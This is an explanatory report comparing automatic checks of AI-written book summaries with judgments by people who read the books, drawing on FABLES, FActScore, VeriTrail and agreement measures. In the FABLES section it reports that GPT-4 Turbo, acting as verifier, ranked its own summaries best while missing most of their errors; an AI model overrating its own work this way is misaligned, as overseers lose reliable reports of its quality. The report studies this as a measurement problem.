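# Checking claims about long texts: how automatic methods compare with people who have read them

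## What is compared: claims, readers and cheaper substitutes

AI systems summarise novels, answer questions about long case files and condense years of hospital notes into a page. Anyone who relies on the result needs to know whether it matches the text. A person who has read the text can judge this best, but human checking is slow and expensive, so most checking uses cheaper methods, often another AI model. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how often these methods agree with people who know the texts.

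R. F. Kuang's 2023 novel *Yellowface* is about a writer, June, who passes off a dead friend's manuscript as her own. An AI summary of the novel claimed that the friend's mother, Patricia Liu, finds out about the manuscript and confronts June. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, asked someone who had read the novel about this claim, and the reader said that Patricia never confronts June.

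A check that requires less reading is to search the book for passages that share words with the claim and look only at those. Kim and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula, to fetch the five best-matching passages of up to 256 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of one, the unit in which models take in text.) Together, the five passages make up about 1% of an average novel in their collection. The claim is false because something never happens in the book. Five passages cannot establish that, though they might well include a scene between Patricia and June.

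The other option is to give a model the claim and the entire book and ask for a verdict. This takes minutes at most and needs no reader, but the verdict may be wrong.

In this report, a claim is a statement about a text that a person can judge true or false against it. An informed reader is someone who read the whole text, or wrote it, before judging. A substitute is any cheaper check used in place of an informed reader. An automatic verifier is a model that receives a claim with some or all of the text and returns a verdict on whether the text supports it. Retrieval means selecting the passages most relevant to the claim and giving the verifier only those. A claim's evidence scope is how much of the text is needed to settle it: a sentence, a passage or, as with Patricia, the whole book.

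Checking a summary claim by claim requires first splitting it into claims, a step called claim decomposition. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 130 summaries as 3,158 claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense on its own. *FActScore* (2023), a method for checking machine-written biographies, splits text into smaller pieces called atomic facts.

A claim is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London. The article never mentioned the year of the election, but a model's summary and the journalist's own both supplied it, 2016. Maynez and colleagues would allow such additions when they are true, though they found that over 90% of the material models had added from outside the source was wrong.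 *FaithBench* (2024) is stricter. If a passage describes water as having a smell, a summary that describes it as odourless is unfaithful, even though water is odourless. The distinction between faithful and true hardly matters for a novel, because its characters exist only in the text, but it matters for a hospital record, because a patient may have an allergy that nobody wrote down.

### Why reading is the bottleneck

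*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests models on a collection of novels that average 98,587 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) estimates, from 190 studies of reading speed in fiction and non-fiction, that adults read English fiction silently at about 260 words a minute. At that speed, the average novel in the collection would take 6.3 hours to read and the longest more than 16. Most adults would finish the average novel in five to eight hours.

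Kim and colleagues paid readers $200 a book to judge the claims in five summaries, which took about 11 hours on average. They hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, so they didn't have to pay for the reading itself. At the same hourly rate, that would have added about $115 a book.

Models no longer face a comparable limit. A context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of them for input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a window of one million. The novels used by Karpinska and colleagues average 127,000 tokens, so GPT-6 Astra could take seven of that length at once.

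### Why famous books make poor tests

Using famous books can reduce the cost of finding readers, because many people have already read a novel like *Pride and Prejudice*. But the novel is also in the models' training data, along with many summaries and essays about it. This problem, called contamination, means that a model may judge a claim correctly from memory, in which case the test doesn't measure how well it handles the text.

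A model can remember a book very well. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the opening words of the Harry Potter novel were enough to extract a nearly perfect copy. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but a verifier needs to remember only the plot, not the wording. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, generated 11,584 questions with answers about 103 novels that have encyclopedia entries. As one of three filters, they put the questions to four leading models without the books and dropped any question that at least one model got right. That filter removed most of the questions, and 1,124 survived all three. Changing the characters' names does not solve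 the problem either. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from well-known novels with the main names swapped, it identified both the original novels and the changes.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries that models write from memory with summaries they write from the full text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 25 classics in both ways. For the memory version, the model got only the title and author. For the other, it got the full text, without the title, and was told to use no prior knowledge. Each model wrote five summaries of each kind per book, which makes 25 pairings, and a model judged which summary in each pair was more complete. A win for memory counted 1, a win for the full text −1 and a draw 0, so a book could score from −25 to 25.

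Summaries written from the full text did better on average than those written from memory for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. But *Ulysses* had scores favouring memory in most set-ups, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some. *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored 19 to 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but −3 to −25 when GPT-4.1 did. Some of the results favouring memory reflect poor full-text summaries more than good memory, since Fu and colleagues found that some of Gemini's full-text summaries of Dante were incomplete.

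The same two models also served as judges. They compared pairs of summaries for completeness without seeing the book, so an invented episode could have counted in a summary's favour. The researchers read a sample of the summaries for the four odd books and mostly agreed with the models, which lends the judgments a little support. The experiment shows that a model can write a competitive summary of a famous book without being given the text, but not that the full-text summaries came from the text alone, because a model told to ignore prior knowledge may still use it.

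Kim and colleagues therefore used novels published in 2023 or 2024, as did Karpinska and colleagues, apart from four classics. This protection weakens as models' knowledge cutoffs move later. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, so rerunning those tests on a current model may measure memory again.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a summary yields 100 claims and an informed reader finds 10 of them false. These numbers are invented but realistic. In the seven novels on which Kim and colleagues compared verifiers with readers, 69 of 723 claims (9.5%) were false, excluding those that readers called partly supported or impossible to verify. A verifier that always answers "supported" would agree with the reader on 90 of the 100 claims but miss all 10 false ones.

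Raw agreement, or accuracy, is the share of claims on which verifier and reader give the same verdict, which is 90% here. Recall is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, here 0 out of 10. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, which is undefined here because the verifier flags no claims. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low unless both are high, and by convention it is 0 in this case. Balanced accuracy is the average of the verifier's accuracy on false claims (0%) and on true claims (100%), so it is 50%, which is what random guessing would average.

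The table sets this verifier beside two others, equally invented, on the same 100 claims.

| Verifier | Raw agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Error rate it reports (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "supported" | 90% | none | 0% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Flags 8 false claims and 8 true ones | 90% | 50% | 80% | 0.62 | 86% | 0.56 | 16% |
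| Flags 10 true claims and no false ones | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 44% | −0.11 | 10% |

A verifier that catches eight errors in ten can have the same raw agreement as a useless one, because most claims are true and they dominate any overall average. People run a verifier to find errors, so its score on false claims matters most. Recall on those claims has to be read alongside precision, since a verifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Recall also rests on few cases. With 10 false claims, each is worth ten percentage points of recall, and with 69, each is worth about one and a half.

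F1 can also mislead. The verifier that always answers "supported" gets an F1 of 0.95 if the score is computed for the true claims instead of the false ones. The score also varies with the error rate of the text being checked. In the *FActScore* data, labelling every fact "not supported" does nothing to separate true facts from false ones, yet it gets an F1 of 71.4 (out of 100) on biographies by InstructGPT, which made many errors, and 30.9 on those by PerplexityAI, which made fewer.

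Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy on these grounds. In one of their cases, two model judges looked for rule violations, which made up 8.3% of the sample. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless items; the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy. In their simulations, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked the systems under test in 75% of cases, compared with 68% when judges were chosen by accuracy and 62% by F1.

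Karpinska and colleagues had readers write claims in pairs, one true and one false, about the same event. Pair accuracy is the share of these pairs in which a model judges both claims correctly. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and answering "true" to everything scores zero.

Chance-corrected measures start from the agreement that two judges would reach by luck, given how often each uses each label. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use Cohen's kappa, which is

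kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the verifier that always answers "supported", chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can be used with more than two judges and with graded scales.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, pairs of model judges agreed on 94–96% of items, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, and kappa was 0.53 to 0.64. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a common test of model judges, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain that whole gap, because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties.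 The correction makes little difference when true and false claims are equally common. When new readers rechecked 152 of Karpinska and colleagues' claims, they agreed with the original labels 97.4% of the time, and alpha was 0.960.

Collot and colleagues object to using kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, to choose a judge. They argue that this correction is irrelevant if the labels are the truth, and that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even for a judge that handles the rare class well. That is fair as long as the labels are the truth. But when informed readers disagree, their verdicts are partly opinion, and it is reasonable to correct for chance.

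### Three questions about agreement

A substitute for human readers can meet one need and fail another. Someone choosing between two summarisers needs the substitute to rank them as readers would. Someone publishing an error rate needs the rate to be accurate. A doctor about to act on a summary needs to know which claims are wrong. A single agreement figure may not show which of these needs the substitute meets.

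The verifier in the table that flags 16 claims catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags about 9% of true ones. A summariser with 10% false claims therefore appears to have 16%, and one with 20% appears to have 23%. The verifier ranks the two correctly, but it overstates both rates and shrinks the gap between them from ten points to seven. Collot and colleagues show that the gap always shrinks, because it is multiplied by recall minus the false-alarm rate. This assumes that the verifier has the same recall and false-alarm rate for both summarisers. If it flags one summariser's claims less readily, the order can flip.

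*FActScore* reports a case of this. People found 58.3% of ChatGPT's facts supported and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's. A verifier built on a small Llama model with retrieval estimated 75.4% and 71.6%, which reverses the order. Its estimate for PerplexityAI was only 0.1 percentage points off, yet its F1 for identifying PerplexityAI's unsupported facts was only 51.1. Its misses and false alarms had cancelled out, as they do for the last verifier in the table, which reports the correct error rate even though every claim it flags is supported.

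Newer model judges also tend to do best on ranking. The three judges in *K-Bench* (2026), which scores AI agents on scientific requests, ranked nine models in nearly the same order, though the judges' average scores differed by as much as a point. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning, two alternative judges kept the main judge's order but scored more leniently. On single items, the main judge's kappa with the majority verdict of an expert panel was about 0.5, while the average kappa between two experts was only 0.43. This doesn't make the model the better judge, because a majority verdict evens out individual mistakes and is easier to match than one person's.

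## FABLES: readers check AI summaries of novels they have read

In early 2024, Kim and colleagues built FABLES, a set of 3,158 claims with readers' verdicts, to find out how often AI summaries of books misreport the story and whether a model can spot the mistakes instead of a reader. The readers judged 77% of the claims faithful. The best automatic verifier, working with the whole book, caught 41 of 69 false claims and wrongly flagged 31 true ones.

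### Finding the readers first

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, all of whom said they had read at least one English book published in 2023 or 2024. They then bought e-books of 26 titles that these readers named. The sample therefore reflects the readers' tastes and is mostly romance, fantasy and thrillers, plus one work of non-fiction, David Grann's *The Wager*. The paper lists earlier publication dates for two of the titles, *Sorrow and Bliss* (2020) and *Flawless* (2022), so models are more likely to have been trained on them.

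Five models summarised the books in February 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights. Several could not process a whole novel at once, so Kim and colleagues used hierarchical merging, in which the model summarises each chunk of the book, then merges neighbouring summaries in pairs until one summary of about 600 tokens remains. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral worked from chunks of 2,048 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo had chunks of 100,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus 180,000, enough to hold most of the books whole.

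GPT-4 then split the summaries into claims, about 24 per summary. It was told to keep each claim to two sentences at most and to include the time, place and cause of an event where possible. Kim and colleagues checked 100 of the claims and could trace every one to its summary. They also checked 20 summaries for omissions and found that 3.8% of the sentences were missing from the claims. Most of these were generic remarks about intrigue and danger.

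Each reader judged all five summaries of a book, in random order. The screen showed the claims on the left and the searchable text of the book on the right. For each claim, readers chose one of four labels: faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They could add a reason, and they supplied quotations from the book for all but 107 claims, for which there were none to find. After the last claim, they wrote a comment on the summary as a whole.

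Paying readers to label the claims cost $5,200, or about $1.65 a claim. Writing the summaries cost $288 in model fees and splitting them into claims cost $8, so the readers' pay made up about 95% of the total.

To check how far a single reader can be trusted, Kim and colleagues found a second person who had read two of the books. The two readers' labels matched on 91.3% of 115 claims and differed on ten. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62. For each of the other 24 books, only one person labeled the claims.

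A second check tested whether each reader labelled claims consistently. For five books, Kim and colleagues looked for claims in the first summary that had equivalents in the last, which the reader reached hours later. They found 46 such pairs, and the reader had given both claims the same label every time. The readers were clearly not labelling at random, but this check cannot detect a misreading that a reader carries from one summary to the next.

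### What the readers found

The models differed a good deal.

| Summariser | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
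| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Chunk size probably doesn't explain Claude's lead, even though Claude had the largest chunks. GPT-4, with chunks of 2,048 tokens, did as well as GPT-4 Turbo with chunks nearly fifty times as long.

Claude's row leaves out two books, *The Guest* and *Same Time Next Year*. For *The Guest*, one of the two partial summaries covered the story and the other described only a table of contents or similar matter. Claude replied that the two did not seem to belong to the same book and would not merge them. GPT-4 split this reply into claims as if it were a summary, and a reader reported that most of them had nothing to do with the novel. Counting the two books lowers Claude's faithful share to 88.9% and raises its unfaithful claims from 12 to 23. Leaving them out is reasonable, since a refusal is not a misreading, but when they are counted, about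 half of the unfaithful claims attributed to Claude come from the pipeline around the model.

Even at Claude's rate, the best in the table, a summary of 23 claims contains about two that a reader would correct. Just four or five of the 130 summaries contained only faithful claims (the paper gives both numbers), and in the worst summary, two-thirds of the claims were wrong or partly wrong.

### Why half of the errors are hard to refute

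Kim and colleagues sorted 205 unfaithful claims by subject, setting aside 42 that needed further explanation from the readers. States, such as a character's traits or a relationship, made up 38.6%, and events made up 31.5%. Another 11.2% concerned causes and effects, and 11.2% concerned the book as a whole, for instance that its narrative is non-linear. The remaining 7.5% were about what a character thinks or feels.

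FABLES also sorts the unfaithful claims by the reasoning needed to reject them. According to one claim about Tess Gerritsen's *The Spy Coast*, Maggie had a brief affair in Bangkok with a doctor named Danny. The reader rejected it because the book directly states that the two are married. A single passage is enough to refute the claim, and a search for the two names would probably find it. Such direct refutation was possible for 36.8% of the unfaithful claims.

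Another claim was that Alex and Jack, in Emma Cline's *The Guest*, bond over their shared experiences. The reader objected that they have none, because Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home, while Alex, whose background the book barely describes, does not live as he does. No single sentence in the novel contradicts the claim, so rejecting it requires combining details about both characters and noticing what the book leaves out. Kim and colleagues class such cases as indirect, along with those in which the reader argues that nothing in the book supports the claim. Indirect cases made up 50.2%. The rest depended on a subjective judgment (7.2%) or on information from outside the text (5.7%).

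An entry from the data that Kim, Chang and colleagues released illustrates the last group. Claude's summary of Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* describes it as the first book in the Icebreaker series. The reader marked this claim unfaithful because the book is the second, and entered no quotation because the book doesn't mention its place in the series. The label is correct both because the claim is false and because the text doesn't support it, but a verifier with only the text could establish only the lack of support. The same reader's overall comment describes the summary's claims as factual, which suggests that a general impression can miss individual errors.

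### Replacing the reader with a model

The readers' labels let Kim and colleagues compare automatic verifiers with people who had read the books. They chose seven books of under 125,000 tokens, each with at least one unfaithful claim. Readers had labeled 654 of the 723 claims about these books faithful and 69 unfaithful. The verifier received one claim at a time with some evidence and had to answer true or false.

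GPT-4 Turbo did this under four conditions. It saw no evidence at all, the quotations that readers had picked out for the claim, the five passages that BM25 retrieved, or the entire book. Claude 3 Opus did it with the entire book only. Kim and colleagues report F1 scores for each label, and F1 is hard to picture. But the number of claims with each label is fixed, so the two scores together determine how many errors a verifier caught (*c*) and how many faithful claims it wrongly flagged (*f*):

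F1 on unfaithful claims = 2*c* / (69 + *c* + *f*)

F1 on faithful claims = 2(654 − *f*) / (654 + (654 − *f*) + (69 − *c*))

For Claude, the scores are 0.582 and 0.955, and solving the two equations gives *c* ≈ 41 and *f* ≈ 31, which match the raw counts in the paper's appendix. In the table, the counts in the two whole-book rows come from that appendix, and the counts in the other three rows come from the equations.

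| Evidence and verifier | F1 on unfaithful claims | Errors caught (of 69) | False alarms (of 654) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 | 55 | 534 | 24% | 49% |
| Readers' quotations, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 57 | 315 | 55% | 67% |
| Five retrieved passages, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 41 | 219 | 66% | 63% |
| Whole book, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 | 28 | 48 | 88% | 67% |
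| Whole book, Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 41 | 31 | 92% | 77% |

Without evidence, GPT-4 Turbo rejected most claims, true or not. Its F1 of 0.17 is what a program would get by flagging every claim.

Kim and colleagues found that the readers' quotations often gave too little context for anyone who didn't know the book. A line such as "he never forgave her" is enough proof only for someone who knows who "he" and "she" are. The quotations covered every part of the reader's reasoning in only just over half of the cases examined. Several readers complained about having to choose quotations, because they could tell at once whether a claim about a theme was right, but the evidence for it was spread across the whole book.

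GPT-4 Turbo caught 28 errors when given the whole book, compared with 41 when given five passages. Its F1 was still higher with the whole book because its false alarms fell from 219 to 48, so F1 alone doesn't show that it missed more errors. The extra text mostly gave the model grounds for accepting true claims, but the model also accepted more false ones.

Claude judged 92% of the 723 claims correctly, only ten more claims than if it had answered "faithful" every time, which would have scored 90.5%. On this basis Kim and colleagues judge Claude too unreliable to replace readers. They are plainly right about certifying a summary, since Claude missed 28 of the 69 errors. But it was better at picking out which claims to check than that verdict suggests. Claude flagged 72 claims, and 57% of them were real errors. An editor who checked only those 72 against the book, a tenth of the total, and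 corrected the errors would have cut the share of false claims from 9.5% to 3.9%.

The appendix also has the data to check whether the verifiers would have ranked the summarisers correctly. The next table gives the share of each summariser's claims that readers called unfaithful and the share that each verifier flagged when given the whole book.

| Summariser | Claims | Readers | Claude 3 Opus as verifier | GPT-4 Turbo as verifier |
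|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 141 | 0.7% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 163 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 16.0% |
| Mixtral | 162 | 11.1% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 124 | 13.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 133 | 16.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |

Claude flagged 10.0% of all claims, close to the true 9.5%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. It also identified the best and worst summarisers correctly, but it moved GPT-4 from second place to fourth. GPT-4 Turbo ranked its own summaries first, with an apparent error rate of 2.4%, while readers ranked them fourth of five. It missed 14 of the 17 errors in them and raised no false alarms. Each summariser's error rate is based on at most 22 errors, so the exact order means little, but GPT-4 Turbo missed so many of its own errors that it is unreliable for ranking summarisers when its own summaries are included.

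Claude alone caught 41 of the 69 errors. Flagging every claim that either model labeled unfaithful would have caught at most 45, because GPT-4 Turbo also missed at least 24 of the 28 errors that Claude missed. Three-quarters of these shared misses needed indirect reasoning, compared with 63% of unfaithful claims across the seven books. Claude's mistakes, counting both missed errors and faithful claims it rejected, often involved material outside the narrative (23.1%), judgments that rest on common sense (20.5%) and mixed-up characters (12.8%).

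The test was also easier than real use would be. Kim and colleagues left out the 126 partly supported claims in the seven books and the 17 that readers could not verify, because those labels are more subjective. These make up one claim in six, and the partly supported claims outnumber the false ones almost two to one. The experiment does not show how a verifier would handle the omitted claims. Claude's verdicts were not cheap, at about $1,070 in total, or at least $1.20 a claim, compared with $1.65 for a reader.

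### Two years on

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are old models, so an F1 of 0.58 in early 2024 does not show how well a verifier can do at the end of 2026. The test would be easy to repeat, since the claims and labels are public and anyone can buy the books, but nobody appears to have published results on the original labels with models from 2025 or 2026. One reason may be that newer models could have been trained on *Sorrow and Bliss* and the other novels. In *STORYSUMM*, a study of short-story summaries that also dates from 2024, the FABLES method was the best automatic check, at about 65% balanced accuracy.

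Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) came closest to repeating the FABLES study in *VeriTrail*. They took 22 of the 26 books, had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 write new summaries by the same merging method, and extracted 734 claims. For 48% of the claims, they could carry over a "faithful" verdict from the original readers. They labelled the rest themselves, so none of the "not fully supported" labels come from the people who had read the books for pleasure. That label is also broader than "unfaithful" in FABLES, because it includes claims that are only partly supported. The scores of the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

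Metropolitansky and Larson gave two models the whole book. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025, caught 17.7% of the unsupported claims, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31.2%. GPT-4o, given the 15 chunks most similar to the claim, caught 69.8%, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. In FABLES, GPT-4 Turbo also missed more errors with the full text than with excerpts. However, Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison is between different models, and neither of the two given whole books was among the strongest of 2025.

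Their own method, VeriTrail, did better by using the intermediate summaries that hierarchical merging produces. For each claim, a model first picks out relevant sentences from the summaries that were merged into the final one and gives a provisional verdict. It then does the same with the texts those summaries were made from, and so on down to the book. When it always continued to the book, VeriTrail with GPT-4o caught 70.8% of unsupported claims, and 76% of its flags were correct. When it stopped at the first unfavourable verdict, it caught 86.5%, but only 44% of its flags were correct.

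Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail's components separately on six of the books and found that the gain came mainly from having a model choose the evidence sentence by sentence instead of relying on similarity scores. Tracing claims through the intermediate summaries did not by itself improve results on novels, and it is possible only when those summaries are available. The thorough setting cost $1.20 per claim, compared with $0.06 for giving GPT-4.1 Mini the whole book.

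### What checking claims cannot show

Every claim in FABLES comes from a summary, so the labels don't measure what the summary left out. The single sentence "Iris Winnow works at a newspaper" could score 100% as a summary of *Divine Rivals*, Rebecca Ross's fantasy about two competing journalists.

GPT-4 Turbo's actual summary of that novel has a subtler gap. It describes Iris's exchange of letters through an enchanted typewriter with a mysterious figure named Carver, and her growing love for Roman, her rival at the paper, but it leaves out that Carver is Roman. One reader complained that a summary of the book omitted this same fact, which the reader called "a huge plot point". Verdicts on individual claims could not have recorded the omission.

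Kim and colleagues therefore coded the complaints in the readers' 130 overall comments. Readers criticised omissions in 52% of Claude's summaries, 65% of GPT-4's and Mixtral's, 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored equally on faithfulness, so checking claims alone would have missed this clear difference between them. Events were the most common omission, with a key event missing from between a third and two-thirds of summaries, depending on the model. Readers also objected to the order of events in 33% to 62% of summaries, a fault that judging each claim separately would also miss. These figures are probably too low, because the readers weren't asked to list every fault and may have left out some they noticed.

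Readers also commented that some summaries gave too much weight to the ending, including at least 20% of Claude's and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. These were the two models that read the books in very large chunks. The reader of *Wildfire*, for instance, thought Claude had given too much room to the epilogue.

For the other four models, the acknowledgements, author biographies and similar material after the story in the e-books were another problem, affecting between 19% and 35% of their summaries. *Six Scorched Roses* is a fantasy romance about Lilith and Vale, with a brief mention of the author's social media accounts at the back. GPT-4 Turbo turned that mention into a parallel plot about an Instagram influencer named Alex, a TikTok creator named Jordan and two more characters, none of whom is in the book. A claim check would catch the invented people but would not show that a large part of the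 summary was about them.

FABLES readers complained that summaries dwelt on the ending, but their comments provide no standard for how much space an ending should get. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) used summaries written by people as the standard. It compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright novels with summaries of the same books by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote four summaries per novel, two from the full text and two from only the title and author. One summary in each pair followed Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries.

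To see how a summary's sentences are distributed across a novel, Hicke and colleagues matched each sentence to the chapters it describes. Two experts did this by hand for four novels, agreeing with a kappa of 0.74 and settling their differences by discussion. A model, GPT-OSS 120B, then did the rest one chapter at a time, so it never had to process a whole novel. It scored an F1 of 0.80 against the experts' matches, which is good enough for averages over 150 books but not for conclusions about one chapter of one book.

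The strongest models now skip about as few chapters as Wikipedia's summaries do. Wikipedia's had no sentence about 22% of chapters, compared with 17% for GPT 5.4 and 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models left out as many as 45%. The models' averages include summaries written from memory, which skipped 42% of chapters, compared with 27% when the model had the text. The share of chapters skipped is a rough measure of what a summary misses, because some chapters matter little to the plot and a sentence about a chapter may still leave out what matters in it.

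AI summaries still lean towards the ending. On a scale where 0 is the first chapter and 1 the last, the average sentence in a Wikipedia summary sits at 0.54, and the average sentence by GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.57. In a novel of 32 chapters, the average in this collection, that is a shift of about one chapter. The average doesn't show that people spread their sentences fairly evenly over the book, while GPT 5.4 clusters them near the end. Larger models tended to lean more than smaller ones, and models leaned more when they had the full text. Summaries written from the title alone were closer to the human pattern in this respect, though they were worse in most others.

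Wikipedia's editors are only one possible standard, and nobody checked that they had read the books, as the readers in FABLES had. Some emphasis on the ending may also suit a reader who wants to know how the story turns out. But the FABLES readers complained in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus emphasized the ending too much, and these counts suggest that GPT 5.4 does the same. Checking individual claims would not have revealed this problem in either model's summaries if every sentence about the ending was true.

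## FActScore and its successors: splitting a text into claims

Many automatic checks of long AI-written texts start by splitting the text into claims, as FABLES did. The way the text is split can itself change the result.

The best-known method is *FActScore*, which Min, Krishna and colleagues designed for AI-written biographies. A model first breaks the biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A person or another model then checks each fact against a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia. For a text *y* with a set of atomic facts *A*, the score is

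*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ *s*(*a*), summed over every fact *a* in *A*,

where *s*(*a*) is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The score is simply the share of supported facts. A model's overall score is the average of *f*(*y*) over its biographies, leaving out requests that it declined.

Sentences are worth splitting into atomic facts because one sentence can mix truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and about 40% contained both supported and unsupported facts. A checker who gives such a sentence a single verdict must either reject all of it for one wrong date or use a label like "partly supported", which people apply differently. Judging each fact separately allows partial credit and shows an editor which words to fix. When two people labelled the same atomic facts, they agreed on 96% of those from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI,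 though these figures aren't corrected for chance agreement.

The formula rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia but much weaker for novels, where readers argue about themes, a plot twist matters more than a character's eye colour, and the narrator may be lying.

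Even for biographies, the score depends on how irrelevant facts are counted. Human labellers could mark a fact as irrelevant to the person, and such facts count against the model. They marked 14.8% of PerplexityAI's facts this way, often because it had copied search results about something else. Leaving these facts out would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

Min and colleagues also built automatic versions and report that these come within two percentage points of the human scores, which is true only if one picks the best version for each model. One version, built on a small Llama model, was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT and 1.4 for InstructGPT, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Another, with ChatGPT as the verifier, was 0.8 points off for PerplexityAI, but 5.1 and 6.8 points too high for the other two. Both versions ranked the three models correctly, but someone scoring a new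 model without human labels would not know which version's score to trust.

### One summary, three splits

Suppose a model summarises part of *Romeo and Juliet* in two sentences: "Romeo kills Tybalt and then secretly marries Juliet. The Prince banishes him from Verona because of the marriage." Anyone who has read the play would object to both sentences, because the wedding comes before the killing and the Prince banishes Romeo for killing Tybalt. The table shows three ways to split this summary by hand and the verdict that reader would give on each piece.

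| Split | Claims and verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By sentence | Romeo kills Tybalt and then secretly marries Juliet (false). The Prince banishes him from Verona because of the marriage (false). | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Atomic facts | Romeo kills Tybalt (true). Romeo marries Juliet (true). The marriage is secret (true). The Prince banishes him from Verona (true, if "him" is Romeo). | 4 of 4 (100%) |
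| Claims with context | Romeo kills Tybalt (true). Romeo secretly marries Juliet after killing Tybalt (false). The Prince banishes Romeo from Verona because Romeo married Juliet (false). | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The atomic split gives a perfect score to a summary that gets the story backwards. Both errors were in the links between events, "then" and "because", which the split removed. The main objection to splitting a narrative is that the whole can be false even when every part is true. A more careful splitter could turn the links into separate facts ("The wedding comes after the killing", "The marriage is the reason for the banishment"), which would lower the score to 4 of 6, or 67%. None of these scores is the correct one, because the number of pieces in a sentence depends on who splits it.

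Such errors are common enough to matter. The FABLES readers found false causes in the summaries and objected to the order of events in summaries by all five models.

Splitting a text into atomic claims can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. "The Prince banishes him from Verona" is true of Romeo and false of everyone else in the play, so it cannot be checked from the claim alone. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found the same fault in the *FActScore* splitter, which produced "His notable film credits include The Game" from an actor's biography without naming the actor.

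Trivial claims distort the score in the other direction. Adding "Romeo is a person", "Juliet is a person" and "Tybalt is a person" to the third split would double its score from 33% to 67% without improving the summary. Real splitters also produce trivial claims. SAFE, a 2024 successor to *FActScore* that uses Google Search, split a remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Splitting has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows that a sentence about plastic bag bans in two states could be divided until one of the claims is "California exists".

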